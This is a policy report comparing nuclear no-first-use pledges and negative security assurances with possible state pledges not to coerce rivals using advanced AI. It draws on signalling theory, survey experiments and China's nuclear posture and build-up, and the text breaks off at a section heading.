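# Nuclear no-first-use pledges and negative security assurances as models for pledges not to coerce rivals with advanced AI

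## What do no-first-use pledges and negative security assurances promise?

A no-first-use pledge is a nuclear-armed state's promise never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, against anyone. A negative security assurance is a narrower promise not to use nuclear weapons, and in some versions not to threaten to use them, against states that have none. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only China (since its first test in 1964) and India pledge no first use, while all but Israel have given some form of negative security assurance.

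Most of the assurances are tied to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which nearly every country has given up the option of building nuclear weapons, while five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept theirs. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons wanted at least a promise that nobody would use such weapons on them. In its yearly survey of nuclear policies, Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) describes the assurances as partly a way to reduce this imbalance of rights and obligations.

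### The wording

China's no-first-use pledge has the plainest wording. Its 2019 defence white paper commits the country to "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". The white paper is reprinted in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a collection of official statements by the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

The American negative security assurance is typical. The United States promises that it "will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against any non-nuclear country that belongs to the NPT and complies with its obligations not to acquire them. The wording appears in *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, the Arms Control Association's fact sheet on all nine nuclear-armed states.

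A positive security assurance is a promise to help a non-nuclear state that is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 255 of 1968, which welcomed the intention of certain states to "provide or support immediate assistance, in accordance with the Charter". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances*, the non-nuclear members of the NPT soon asked for negative assurances as well, because they thought these offered more protection. Their view is understandable because help under a positive assurance comes only after an attack or threat, and the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto.

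A sole-purpose statement declares that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. The United States has come close to making one but has not done so. In 2010 the Obama administration set the objective of making deterrence of nuclear attack "the sole purpose of U.S. nuclear weapons", and in 2022 the Biden administration called deterring nuclear attack the weapons' "fundamental role", which leaves room for other roles. A sole-purpose statement can still be weaker than a no-first-use pledge. It describes what the weapons are for, so a president who believed an enemy nuclear strike was hours away might fire first and still claim to have complied with it.

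### Who is protected, from what, and how firmly

A no-first-use pledge covers all states, including nuclear rivals, until someone else uses a nuclear weapon. Negative security assurances cover only states without nuclear weapons, and not always all of them. The American and British assurances, for example, are limited to members of the NPT. Positive assurances usually cover the same group. A sole-purpose statement does not specify which states it covers.

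Some pledges cover only the use of nuclear weapons, while others also cover threats to use them. China's no-first-use pledge covers only use, but its assurance to non-nuclear states also covers threats. A state that has pledged no first use can still threaten nuclear retaliation, since its deterrent depends on that threat. A threat to strike first would contradict the pledge but, strictly speaking, would not break it. The American, British, Chinese and North Korean negative assurances all mention threats, while India's refers only to "non-use against non-nuclear weapon States".

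The pledges differ mostly in their exceptions. In 1995 the United States, Russia, Britain and France all excluded from their assurances any non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". Russia has since widened its exception. Its November 2024 doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the participation or support of a nuclear one as a joint attack. Hiroshima Prefecture also quotes a May 2025 Russian statement that countries under another power's nuclear umbrella cannot expect the universal assurances given to others. That would leave Germany, Poland and Japan without such an assurance from Russia.

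Britain excludes from its assurance any state in material breach of the NPT. By this it means developing or trying to acquire nuclear weapons, not merely falling short on inspections or procedure. It also reserves the right to review its assurance in light of chemical and biological weapons or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact". The first Trump administration added a similar caveat to the American assurance in 2018, with cyber capabilities in mind, and the Biden administration removed it in 2022. India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack, so its no-first-use pledge still allows it to use nuclear weapons first in those cases.

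Very few of these promises are legally binding. Most are unilateral statements that a government can withdraw at any time. The exceptions are the protocols to treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose states have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out. A nuclear state that ratifies such a protocol is legally bound not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All five NPT nuclear states have ratified the protocol for Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States has signed but not ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, and none of the five has signed the one for Southeast Asia. Some of the five attached reservations when they signed or ratified. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly again voted for effective international arrangements on negative assurances, by 120 to none, with 60 abstentions. Most of the states that could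 give such assurances abstained, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

### Declarations and forces

All of these texts are declaratory policy, which is what a government says in public about when it would use its weapons. Force posture, by contrast, is what weapons a state has, how many, where it keeps them and how quickly it can use them. It includes whether the state can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before that attack lands. A president can change declaratory policy in one speech, but submarines and warning satellites take years to build, and outsiders can observe at least some of them.

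A state can change its nuclear forces without changing its declared doctrine. In a March 2026 speech reprinted in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, President Macron said that French doctrine would remain strictly defensive. He also announced that France would add warheads, stop publishing figures on its arsenal and send elements of its strategic air forces to allied countries for limited periods.

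Something similar is happening in the United States. In late November, Donlevy's *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (2026) still quoted the 2022 text as American policy. By then a Senate committee had voted to let the Pentagon develop two new theatre-range nuclear weapons, in addition to a sea-launched cruise missile already in development. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes planned changes to employment guidance, the instructions officers use to draw up nuclear plans. The changes would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Officials defend them as a way to deter rivals from using such weapons. The association worries that Washington will come to rely more on threats to start a nuclear war.

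The main American objection to no first use is also that a state's forces may not match its pledge. In 2025 China again proposed that the five NPT nuclear states negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least make a political statement to that effect. American diplomats called the proposal "non-credible" and "unverifiable", and asked what value a Chinese statement had when China's nuclear build-up appeared to contradict it.

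### Reasons to keep first use open

Conventional weakness is the oldest reason for refusing to pledge no first use. A state that expects to lose a conventional war may want its enemy to believe that it would respond with nuclear weapons. Pakistan has built short-range nuclear weapons to counter India's "Cold Start" strategy of rapid conventional attack, and it does not rule out using them first. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to those of Belarus. Until 2024, it reserved that right only for conventional attacks that put the very existence of the state in jeopardy.

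A nuclear state may also avoid a no-first-use pledge because of its allies. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear state threatens to use its forces to defend an ally, and an ally facing a stronger neighbour may not want its protector to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Biden administration considered no first use and rejected it in its 2022 review. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, its stated reason was that some rivals have non-nuclear weapons that can do strategic-level damage, and that certain allies are particularly vulnerable to them. The same reasoning applies to chemical and biological weapons. A state that has renounced both and promised to use nuclear weapons only against nuclear attack must answer a biological attack by conventional means.

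Several governments go further and refuse to specify where their threshold lies. This policy of deliberately leaving unclear whether a nuclear response is possible is called calculated ambiguity. "Our red lines are not clear," Macron said in March 2026. "They cannot be." Pakistani officials give the most concrete justification, arguing that a clear line would let India's army do anything just short of it. China, by contrast, argued in its November 2025 white paper on arms control that nuclear states would reduce the risk of nuclear war by abandoning deterrence based on first use.

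### The nine states in 2026

| State | No-first-use pledge | Assurance to non-nuclear states | Main exceptions | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes, for NPT members | States not complying with non-proliferation obligations | 2022 review, repeated May 2025; new strategy in preparation |
| Russia | No; dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993 | Yes, with wide exceptions | Attack with a nuclear state's support; states under a nuclear umbrella | November 2024 doctrine; May 2025 statement |
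| Britain | No | Yes, for NPT members | Material breach of the NPT; right to review over other weapons and technologies | 2025 defence review |
| France | No | Yes, for NPT members | Breach of non-proliferation obligations; in the 1995 text, attack alongside a nuclear state | May 2025 statement; March 2026 speech on doctrine |
| China | Yes | Yes, unconditional | None stated | November 2025 white paper |
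| India | Yes | Yes | Major chemical or biological attack | October 2025 statement |
| Pakistan | No | Yes, unconditional | None stated | No significant change in 2025 |
| Israel | No statement | None | Does not apply | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | No; a 2022 law allows first use | Yes, conditional | States that join an attack together with a nuclear state | 2022 law; no significant change in 2025 |

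Older lists often credit North Korea with a conditional no-first-use pledge, which it made in 2016. However, its law of September 2022 allows first use, and its leaders have repeatedly raised that option since. Its assurance to non-nuclear states is also weaker than it appears, because South Korea, the non-nuclear state it threatens most often, is an American ally and so easily falls under the exception.

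Hiroshima Prefecture found that none of the five NPT nuclear states changed its position on no first use or negative security assurances in 2025. Diplomacy in 2026 brought no new promises from them either. By the fourth revision of the draft final document at that spring's NPT review conference, negotiators had removed or weakened passages that included a reference to no first use and stronger wording on legally binding assurances, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that its president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration,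 reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it contains neither a no-first-use pledge nor a security assurance.

### Why compare these promises with AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that the United States develops AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. Some analysts expect such a lead to produce a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest stress that this may not be possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to something short of disaster, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. But a rival that believes, even mistakenly, that it will soon be at the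 leader's mercy may launch a preventive attack, which is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be in a worse position later. Analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. One proposed remedy is for the leading state to promise restraint and make the promise believable. Nuclear states have been making promises of that kind for six decades, with mixed success.

In this report, a non-coercion pledge is a public promise by a state not to use advanced AI, or capabilities derived from it, to coerce other states. Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make another state do something or stop doing it. Such a pledge would cover more than the restraint Patell and Guest discuss, which concerns only threats to a country's survival. A state could use AI-enabled cyber-attacks to win a trade dispute or move a border without threatening a rival's survival. Negative security assurances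 are a closer model than no-first-use pledges, which matter most between states that can strike back. Like a non-coercion pledge, these assurances are made by states that have the weapon to states that don't, and many of them cover threats as well as use.

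## When does a rival have reason to believe a promise of restraint?

American diplomats called China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty "non-credible". That word has a fairly exact meaning in signalling theory, which economists developed in the 1970s and political scientists later applied to war and diplomacy. The theory concerns what one side can learn from the other's statements when it knows the other has a motive to lie. People who think nuclear pledges are empty rely on this theory, as do many who think they matter.

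### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make or break, so that a deceitful state would make it as readily as a sincere one. Suppose a rival puts the probability that a leading state is hostile at *p*, where "hostile" means that the state would coerce others if it could. The leading state then promises not to. By Bayes' rule, the rival's new estimate should be:

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

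Here *h* is the chance that a hostile state would make the promise, and *b* is the chance that a benign one would. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the rival's estimate stays at *p*. They may well be equal, because a hostile state also wants its rivals to relax.

A rival has reason to believe a promise of restraint in two cases. The first is when hostile states are less willing than others to make the promise, so the rival learns something about the state's aims from it. The second is when the promise makes coercion unprofitable even for a hostile state, so the rival can relax without learning anything about the state's aims. Either kind of promise usually requires the state to give something up.

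### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal costly. Tying hands means making it costly to break a commitment later, and sinking costs means spending something at the outset. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by separating when a state bears a cost from whether that cost depends on what it does later.

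A public vow to defend an ally ties a president's hands. The vow carries no penalty if the president honours it, but a president who abandons the ally loses standing with voters and other governments, a loss called an audience cost. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) modelled crises in which audience costs grow as a public confrontation continues, so a leader who keeps escalating reveals a real willingness to fight.

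A state cannot recover sunk costs, such as the money spent building a military base abroad, whatever it does next. Mobilising troops is the standard example, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation also ties a state's hands, because it improves the odds of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Leaders sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, but not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

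The state pays installment costs later, again whatever it does. Once a foreign base is built, someone has to guard and maintain it, and Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. The state pays reducible costs at the outset but recovers some or all of the money if it keeps its word. Quek's example is a civil defence programme like the one President Kennedy began during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Shelters are expensive, but they make a war less damaging to the state that built them, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. For a promise of restraint, a reducible cost would be most like a tenant's deposit.

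Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Depends on later conduct? | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
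|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | At the outset | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At the outset, recoverable | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high-cost signal made the threat more believable than a free one did, except when the state paid in installments, where the difference could be due to chance. A low-cost signal helped only when the state could get its money back. In the other three experiments it did no better than a free signal, perhaps because a small gesture suggests that the state was unwilling to make a bigger one. If promises work like threats in this respect, a government that backs a non-coercion pledge with a token gesture may be no more believable than one that only makes the pledge.

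Leaders may read signals differently from the public, and from each other. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a similar experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved a state looked to them, but their general views on foreign policy affected how much they believed a signal, more than their military or political experience did. The same promise may therefore reassure one faction in a rival government but not another.

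### How assurances differ from threats

These studies concern threats rather than assurances such as a non-coercion pledge, but a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it implies "And if you stop I won't". A person who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars neglected assurances during the Cold War because mutual nuclear vulnerability made the superpowers' assurances easy to believe.

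A state watching a rival pull ahead in AI is in much the same position as Schelling's listener. It can wait or attack early, and waiting makes sense only if it expects the leader to leave it alone afterwards.

A strong state's threats are easier to believe because it can carry them out easily, but its assurances are harder to believe because it can also come back with another demand. This trade-off is called the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a state's threats more believable tend to make its assurances less so. The dilemma may help explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. Cebul and colleagues cite a 2003 review that found no complete success among 15 prominent American attempts.

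In 2010 the political scientist Todd Sechser named a related problem "Goliath's Curse". He argued that a weak state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to build a reputation for toughness and deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is often enough: the weak state expects further demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving in. On both accounts, the weak state refuses because it fears further demands.

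Iraq and Libya show how much the assurance can matter. Before the 2003 invasion, the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the weapons it believed he had, so he had little reason to comply. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against his government, and any state considering an American assurance can now take that into account.

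A government can also make a sincere promise and then change its mind, or lose an election to people who never agreed with the promise. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They think it would be especially severe with advanced AI, because no official has ever held the kind of power a decisive strategic advantage would bring. Rivals may assume that such power would change whoever held it.

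### Can a reputation for restraint help?

Cebul and colleagues tested whether a record of keeping agreements can offset the effect of military strength. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations afterwards. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Participants also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands or that it had pressed Vietnam to reopen the deal.

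The good record raised belief in China's assurance from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, and had no detectable effect on belief in its threat. Military superiority lowered belief in the assurance from 1.99 to 1.81 and raised belief in the threat by about twice as much, from 1.78 to 2.18. A state can therefore at least partly escape the assurance dilemma, because a good record can make it more trustworthy without making it look weaker. Participants who read about the good record were also about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

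The researchers repeated the analysis on the 296 participants who were over 40 and had a degree, as a rough stand-in for policymakers. China's record had a larger effect on belief in its assurance in this group, at 0.49 points instead of 0.34. Both effects are modest, and they come from one or two sentences about past behaviour in a survey where nothing was at stake. A record built over decades might count for more, or people might explain it away.

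The result also poses a problem for anyone designing a non-coercion pledge. In the experiment, a reputation for restraint made people more willing to give in to a coercive demand, so a state could cultivate that reputation to coerce others more easily.

### Do leaders pay for breaking a promise of restraint?

Audience costs are the most obvious backing for a public pledge, but it is unclear whether voters would impose them. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might want to punish the breach but be unable to if the leading state no longer needed their cooperation.

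Experimental evidence is mixed on whether the public punishes leaders who break promises of restraint. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapprove of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, and Quek found in 2017 that the public punishes leaders who break a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino failed to replicate the 2015 result in 2023. According to Patell and Guest, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei concluded that such punishment, known as audience costs, can make assurances credible.

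Rivals also have to know that these audience costs exist. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, surveyed 1,404 people in the United States and found that the public in a threatened country recognises that a foreign leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. Their study, too, was about threats. Historians have been more sceptical than experimenters. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

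### A worked example

Suppose a state is about to take the lead in AI, and its rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is hostile. A hostile leader would gain 10 from coercing the rival. Any other leader would lose 1, so it would not coerce the rival. The rival will attack early if it puts the chance of coercion above 30%. Its 40% estimate could be badly wrong.

| What the leader does | Hostile leader's gain from coercing | Chance of coercion | What the rival does |
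|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10 | 40% | Attacks |
| Makes a free promise | 10 | 40% | Attacks |
| Makes a promise that costs 6 to break | 10 − 6 = 4 | 40% | Attacks |
| Makes a promise that costs 12 to break | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0% | Waits |
| Pays 5 up front | 10 (the 5 is gone either way) | 40% | Attacks |
| Visibly cuts the gain to 4, and makes a promise that costs 6 to break | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0% | Waits |

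The promise with no penalty for breaking it fails because both kinds of leader make it. A penalty of 6 fails because a hostile leader would still gain by coercing the rival. With a penalty of 12, the rival may be no surer than before of the leader's aims, but it waits because even a hostile leader would lose by coercing it.

The up-front payment fails because a hostile leader can pay the 5, avoid the attack, coerce the rival anyway and end up 5 ahead. Raising the payment does not help. If an early attack would cost either kind of leader an amount *A*, a benign leader would pay up to *A* to prevent it. A hostile leader would pay up to *A* + 10, because it would also be buying the chance to coerce. Any payment large enough to deter the hostile leader would therefore deter the benign one too. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about sunk and installment costs where the prize is a decisive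 strategic advantage. Sunk costs can make a threat credible because a state that is willing to fight gains more from being believed than one that is bluffing, but with a promise of restraint, the state that means to cheat gains more.

The last row combines a promise with a change in force posture. A state might give up or disable some of the capabilities it would need for coercion, so that it would gain less from trying. What it would lose by breaking its promise, which was too little to deter it before, is then enough. The rival has to be able to see the change but need not be certain that it is real. If the rival thought there was only a one-in-four chance that it was, it would put the chance of coercion at three-quarters of 40%, or 30%, and would hold off.

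This example keeps the prize fixed at 10, although it would probably grow if the leader pulled further ahead.

### What a promise can convey without a cost

The cheap-talk argument assumes that hostile states make the promise just as readily as benign ones. In the example, if benign leaders always promised and hostile leaders did so only 64% of the time, a promise would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is hostile from 40% to just under 30%. Defenders of declarations therefore need to show only that promising is somewhat less attractive to a state that plans to cheat, or that having promised makes cheating somewhat harder.

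A published promise could restrain a government by strengthening internal opposition to coercion. It gives officials, legislators and officers who oppose coercion a text to cite, and those who favor coercion have to explain why it no longer applies. If that opposition stopped a hostile leader one time in four, a rival that had put the chance of coercion at 40% could lower its estimate to 30%. This account of how governments work is plausible, but military plans would be better evidence for it than speeches. It also offers much less reassurance to a deeply suspicious rival. A rival that started at 80% would need the opposition to succeed more than six times in ten to reach the same 30%.

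Repeated dealings can also make a promise more believable. In 2005 the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states value a reputation for honesty because being caught bluffing weakens their later threats. The same reasoning applies to assurances, as long as a state expects to need trust again. Patell and Guest add that regular diplomacy gives a rival fresh evidence about whether the leader's aims have changed. However, they regard private assurances as a standard example of cheap talk and would use them only alongside costlier measures.

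Research on threats gives some support to the idea that statements can convey information even when they cost nothing to make. In Quek's sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants found the costless threat credible. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) discusses a case in which Germany told Russia its position privately and in noncommittal terms, with no domestic audience or explicit cost behind the message. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) analyses a model in which threats are costless, but larger demands still make a state look more willing to fight for a better outcome.

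Rivals may likewise have more reason to believe a specific promise than a general one. A general pledge "not to coerce" rules out very few acts that anyone could later prove. A pledge not to disable another country's power grid or interfere with its missile warning gives up particular options, and a breach would be easier to identify. A government that wants to keep one of those options has a reason to resist the wording, and its rivals can see which wording it resists. When Britain reserved the right to review its nuclear assurance in light of "emerging technologies", other governments learned which option it wanted to keep.

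## What has China promised since 1964, and do its forces bear it out?

China has pledged no first use for longer than any other state, and for most of that time its nuclear force was what one would expect if the pledge were sincere. Since 2020 it has expanded that force faster than ever before while repeating the same pledge. Either the larger force is inconsistent with the pledge, or China now needs it to carry out the same policy.

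### The pledge from 1964 to 2025

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, its government declared in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that China would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. It presented the bomb as a defence against American nuclear threats, and asked how anyone could believe in the peaceful aims of heavily armed states that would not even promise not to use their weapons. This argument treats a refusal to promise as evidence of bad intentions, but it gives no reason to trust the intentions of a state that does promise.

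The 1964 statement gave no separate assurance to states without nuclear weapons. China only proposed a world summit at which all the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against such states or against each other. The omission mattered because a no-first-use pledge lapses once another state uses a nuclear weapon, which would have left that state's non-nuclear allies unprotected.

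China gave its negative security assurance in stages, and MCIS and CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2010* (2010), a collection of documents from two research centres, reprints the texts. In June 1978 China told the United Nations that it was "ready to undertake this commitment", which it thought all nuclear states should make at once. By April 1982 it said it had already given the assurance "unconditionally", ruling out both nuclear threats and nuclear use against any country or zone without nuclear weapons. On 5 April 1995, twelve days before a conference on extending the NPT, it repeated this assurance and its no-first-use pledge, and added a positive security assurance. Unlike the other four NPT nuclear states, it attached no exceptions to its negative assurance.

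In its 2006 defence white paper, China repeated the assurance to non-nuclear states and said it would not enter an arms race, according to *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. China's April 2013 defence white paper did not mention the no-first-use pledge.

*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recounts the argument that followed. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed to two further signs of a change. Chinese wording had moved from "is adhering" to "has adhered", and Xi Jinping had left out the pledge when he addressed the country's missile force in December 2012. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, replied that the new white paper had a different format from earlier ones and was not meant to restate nuclear policy in full. She added that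 it still gave the missile force only two nuclear tasks, deterring nuclear attack and "carrying out nuclear counterattacks".

Yao was right about the policy. The 2019 white paper included the pledge, and its nuclear passages largely repeated the wording of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*. Cheng thinks Beijing now knows how closely Americans read these documents, so another omission would probably be deliberate. Verb tenses are a less reliable guide, because China's latest white paper uses both "has always remained committed" and "commits" when describing its no-first-use policy.

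China renewed its no-first-use pledge and its unconditional negative security assurance in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published on 27 November 2025. It also promised to keep its nuclear capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security" and never to join a nuclear arms race. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the document the most definitive account of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, but finds little in it to explain China's nuclear build-up. In the document, China criticises "a certain country", plainly the United States, for its missile defences and large arsenal, but does not mention its own new missile silos. The closest it comes is a remark that it is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile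 penetration, and rapid response".

China also argues in the white paper that, as things stand, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and it gives its no-first-use pledge as an example. A rival worried that such pledges are empty would rather see the numbers and locations of weapons, which are harder to fake than intentions.

### What a retaliatory force looks like

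A state that plans only to retaliate needs enough warheads that those surviving an enemy's first strike could do damage the enemy would not accept. It can aim at cities, so it doesn't need many warheads or very accurate ones. It can also store its warheads apart from its missiles and manage without early warning, because retaliation would still be terrible if it came a day late. Separate storage makes it difficult for the state to launch a surprise attack, because crews would first have to move and mount the warheads, and an enemy might see them doing it.

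A state that planned to use nuclear weapons first would want different forces. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would need many accurate warheads on missiles ready to launch. To stop an invasion fleet or frighten an enemy into negotiating, it would want accurate low-yield weapons, which can destroy a military target with less damage to its surroundings.

Numbers are harder to interpret than this suggests, because the size of a retaliatory force depends on what its enemy can do. The number of warheads that arrive in retaliation is roughly:

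warheads owned × share that survive the first strike × share that get past missile defences

Suppose a state has 200 warheads, a fifth of them would survive an enemy's first strike, and half of the survivors would get through its defences, so 20 would arrive. If the enemy's missiles and defences improved enough to halve both shares, only 5 would arrive, and the state would need 800 warheads for 20 to arrive. A state can therefore quadruple its arsenal without changing its aim. But if it struck first, it would have all 800 warheads to use.

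### China's forces before 2019

China's early leaders wanted a small nuclear force. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that it "should not be large", and a year later Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to describe the force China then built. By the 1980s its main enemy was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped expanding the force and stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for warheads. It had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, which was then a near-ally. Even in 2019 China had only about 290 warheads, fewer than half of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland.

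China kept these warheads apart from their missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to an estimate presented at Princeton University. China also had no system for detecting an attack in time to launch before it landed. According to Cheng, it had no interest in one, because its strategists believed they did not need it if their forces could survive an attack.

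China's nuclear plans never matched its pledges perfectly. Under a plan approved in 1965, some Chinese missiles were meant to target American bases in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. The 1965 plan predates China's unconditional assurance to non-nuclear states, but targeting those bases would still conflict with the assurance, because a nuclear strike on an American base in Japan would be a strike on a non-nuclear state, and the assurance makes no exception for retaliation.

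### The build-up since 2020

In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin. These silos are for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch quickly because the fuel is already inside. China is also adding 30 silos to the 18 it already had for its older liquid-fuel missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) call this the largest expansion in the history of the Chinese arsenal in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' annual estimate. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and amount to about three-quarters of the American intercontinental force.

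They put the arsenal at about 620 warheads. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, an Arms Control Association article, reports that the Pentagon's December 2025 estimate was in the low 600s, much as it had been a year earlier. The Pentagon found that production had slowed but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

These estimates are not independent. Kristensen and colleagues' total exceeds 600 only because they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of those silos, but the researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China may have loaded them when no satellite was overhead. American projections have also been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's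 count in 2020 was still in the low 200s.

Most of China's warheads remain in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates in notes to the federation's force table that about 34, less than 6% of the total, were on missiles in January 2026, but stresses how uncertain the figure is. China describes its peacetime alert level as "moderate". The Pentagon says some missile units stand at higher readiness, while others keep launchers, missiles and warheads separate. It also says brigades practise having a battalion ready to launch rapidly.

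China's early-warning system has changed more. The Pentagon believes that China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and Cheng lists large warning radars at five sites. In December 2024 China test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would have to do if an attack were on its way. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Logan and Saunders (2025) conclude that China has all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning system but does not appear to have adopted the posture yet.

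The evidence on low-yield weapons is weaker, since satellite images cannot show a warhead's design. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing weapons of less than 10 kilotons, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. They would suit the DF-26, an accurate regional missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Cheng suspects that China wants such weapons partly to deter American use of similar ones and partly to have more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

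| Feature | Fits retaliation only | Would suit first use | China before about 2019 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Few | Many | About 290 | About 620; Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030 |
| Storage | Apart from missiles | On missiles | Apart | Mostly apart; about 34 may be on missiles |
| Readiness | Hours or days | Minutes | Slow | "Moderate", with some units on higher alert |
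| Early warning | None needed | Linked to forces on alert | None | Satellites and radars; launch on warning possible but apparently not adopted |
| Silos | Few | Many, loaded | 18 | 350 more built or under construction; perhaps 100 loaded |
| Warhead types | Large, for use against cities | Accurate and low-yield | Large, some of several megatons | Low-yield weapons probably in development |

China has moved towards first use in every row of the table, most in what it has built and least in how it keeps its warheads from day to day.

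### Why silos and early warning point both ways

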